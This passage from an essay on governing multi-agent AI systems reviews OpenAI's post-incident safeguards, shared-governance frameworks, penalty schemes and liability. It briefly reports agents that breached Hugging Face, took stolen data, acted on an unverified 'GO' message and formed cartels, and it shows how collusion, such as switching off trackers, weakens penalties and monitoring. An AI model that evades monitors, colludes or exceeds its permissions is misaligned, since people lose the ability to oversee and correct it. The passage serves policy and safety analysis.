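The first layer relies on the sandbox economy, an idea from *Virtual Agent Economies*. A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. It may arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy may be more or less permeable. If the boundary is permeable, a crash among the agents can spread to people's savings. Sealing it completely would prevent this but make the economy worthless, since nothing the agents made could leave it.

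One compromise is to give agents their own currency. If they could spend only agent credits, and people limited how quickly anyone could turn credits into dollars, a collapse in the value of credits would affect the outside economy more slowly. Another is to have a person approve every action with outside effects, but this soon becomes impractical. If 1,000 agents each propose ten such actions an hour and a reviewer spends a minute on each, keeping up over an eight-hour day would take about 167 reviewers.

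The researchers expect a permeable economy to emerge by accident unless something changes. No single company controls the boundary, and a company that seals off its own agents loses business while its competitors' agents stay connected. Keeping the boundary tight therefore requires an agreement.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did not have this difficulty after July because it owned all the agents involved. Under its August plan, high-risk work no longer has direct or indirect access to the internet, and the agents run inside virtual machines behind two independent sets of network restrictions. AI monitors also examine the agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests. Earlier monitoring had focused on everyday coding work and largely neglected these stages.

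The plan also shifts the burden of proof to those who want work to continue after a severe alert. In June, staff let the test go on even after discovering the message board. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If on-call staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. Agents can still do a lot in that hour. On the night the July board began, they posted about 400 messages an hour.

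Later measures shorten the last step. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room on its *Safety* page as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Nine days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that training now takes place offline, that work halts automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet, and that models stop producing output within 35 seconds of being told to. In 35 seconds, a program like those in Anthropic's bandwidth experiment could send about 1,000 more requests. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools.

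OpenAI estimates that its August monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but it probably overstates how well the monitors work, since the company already knew what they had to find. Outsiders may soon provide a better check. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It has also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of an advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

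The company also plans to train the agents further to resist messages from unverified channels, such as the "GO" that one July agent mistook for permission. Anderson warns that this can go too far, because agents that resist others' influence may hold on to their own goals more tightly and become harder to correct. Training of this kind also contributed to Claude's cartels.

### When nobody owns the whole group

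A company can't order such changes for agents that belong to others. In their August 2026 framework, written for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues therefore sort systems by how much governance the agents share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept shared rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A business's system can change tiers without the business noticing. If a customer sends an AI agent to talk to a shop's chatbot, the shop no longer governs every agent in the system.

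The framework helps a company see which controls it can apply and which are outside its reach, but it deliberately prescribes none. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026), which came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, focuses on what companies and governments would have to build together. Its five parts are identifying agents, evaluating them in groups, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents early, and rewarding responsible behaviour through liability, insurance and purchasing rules. These overlap heavily with the four layers. The memo adds little evidence that the measures work, but it shows that people from policy, law and industry were converging on a similar list.

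In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Law argue that good agents may not be enough. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with full holds. The next day, some of the ninety will question whether turning back was worthwhile. People have laws, reputations and norms that make restraint worthwhile, but agents so far have nothing comparable. Bariach and Law want as much investment in creating such conditions for agents as in aligning individual models.

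Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, doubt that norms would hold without penalties, since AI systems may lack the guilt and concern for reputation that make people follow them. They propose a public "governance graph", a map of the standings an agent can have, such as warned, fined or suspended, and of what moves it from one to another. A monitor reads the agents' actions and messages, and a controller applies the penalties. Let Δ*u* be the most an agent can gain by breaking a rule and *S* the penalty. If

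*S* > Δ*u*,

no agent gains by breaking the rule alone. This works whatever the agent's inner goals are, as long as it responds to the penalty.

The condition assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only a fraction *p*, the penalty has to exceed Δ*u*/*p*. For example, if ignoring the whale warning earns a boat $10,000 and inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must be more than $40,000. The proof also covers only boats that act alone. If the ten captains agree to switch off their trackers and inspectors then catch only one in 20, a $50,000 fine costs each captain $2,500 on average, less than the $10,000 each gains. Penalties are therefore weakest when the members of a group help one another, which is also what makes the group dangerous. A companion paper applies the scheme to pricing agents, where this kind of collusion is the main concern.

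### Who answers for the harm?

Somebody has to pay the penalties and deposits. Lepore observes in *Is A.I. Above the Law?* (2026) that the July agents' conduct would probably have been a felony if people had done it. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott considers an AI agent a tool that its developer creates and its user deploys, not the legal agent of either. Mik welcomes this view in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) because, if an AI agent is a tool, its ability to act independently is no reason to depart from existing law.

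That is a good starting point when one company owns all the agents. It is harder to apply to the financial report based on stolen data, because the four agents involved belonged to four companies. The company whose agent took the data might say that nobody could have foreseen it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape responsibility just because the exact path to a harm was new or obscure. This would help the victim's case against that company, but it doesn't settle how much the others owe.

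Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be responsible for each agent. This is necessary, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility for a harm that no single agent caused. Companies that accept common rules could agree in advance on each company's share, or pay into an insurance pool that compensates victims before anyone has worked out which agent did what. Companies whose agents interact on the open internet may have no such agreement or pool.

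Some harms have no obvious culprit even when every record is complete. Baronchelli points out that a person authorised each bargain between two agents, but nobody authorised the prices and customs that emerge from thousands of bargains. The people who lose out may not notice. In a marketplace that Anthropic ran for 69 employees, Claude agents did all the haggling, and in some runs each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. In two simulated runs, a broken folding bicycle fetched $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did. Baronchelli asks whether somebody harmed by such an outcome can reach a person with the authority to put it right. That person exists if all the agents have one owner, but if they have many owners, somebody would first have to create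 that role.
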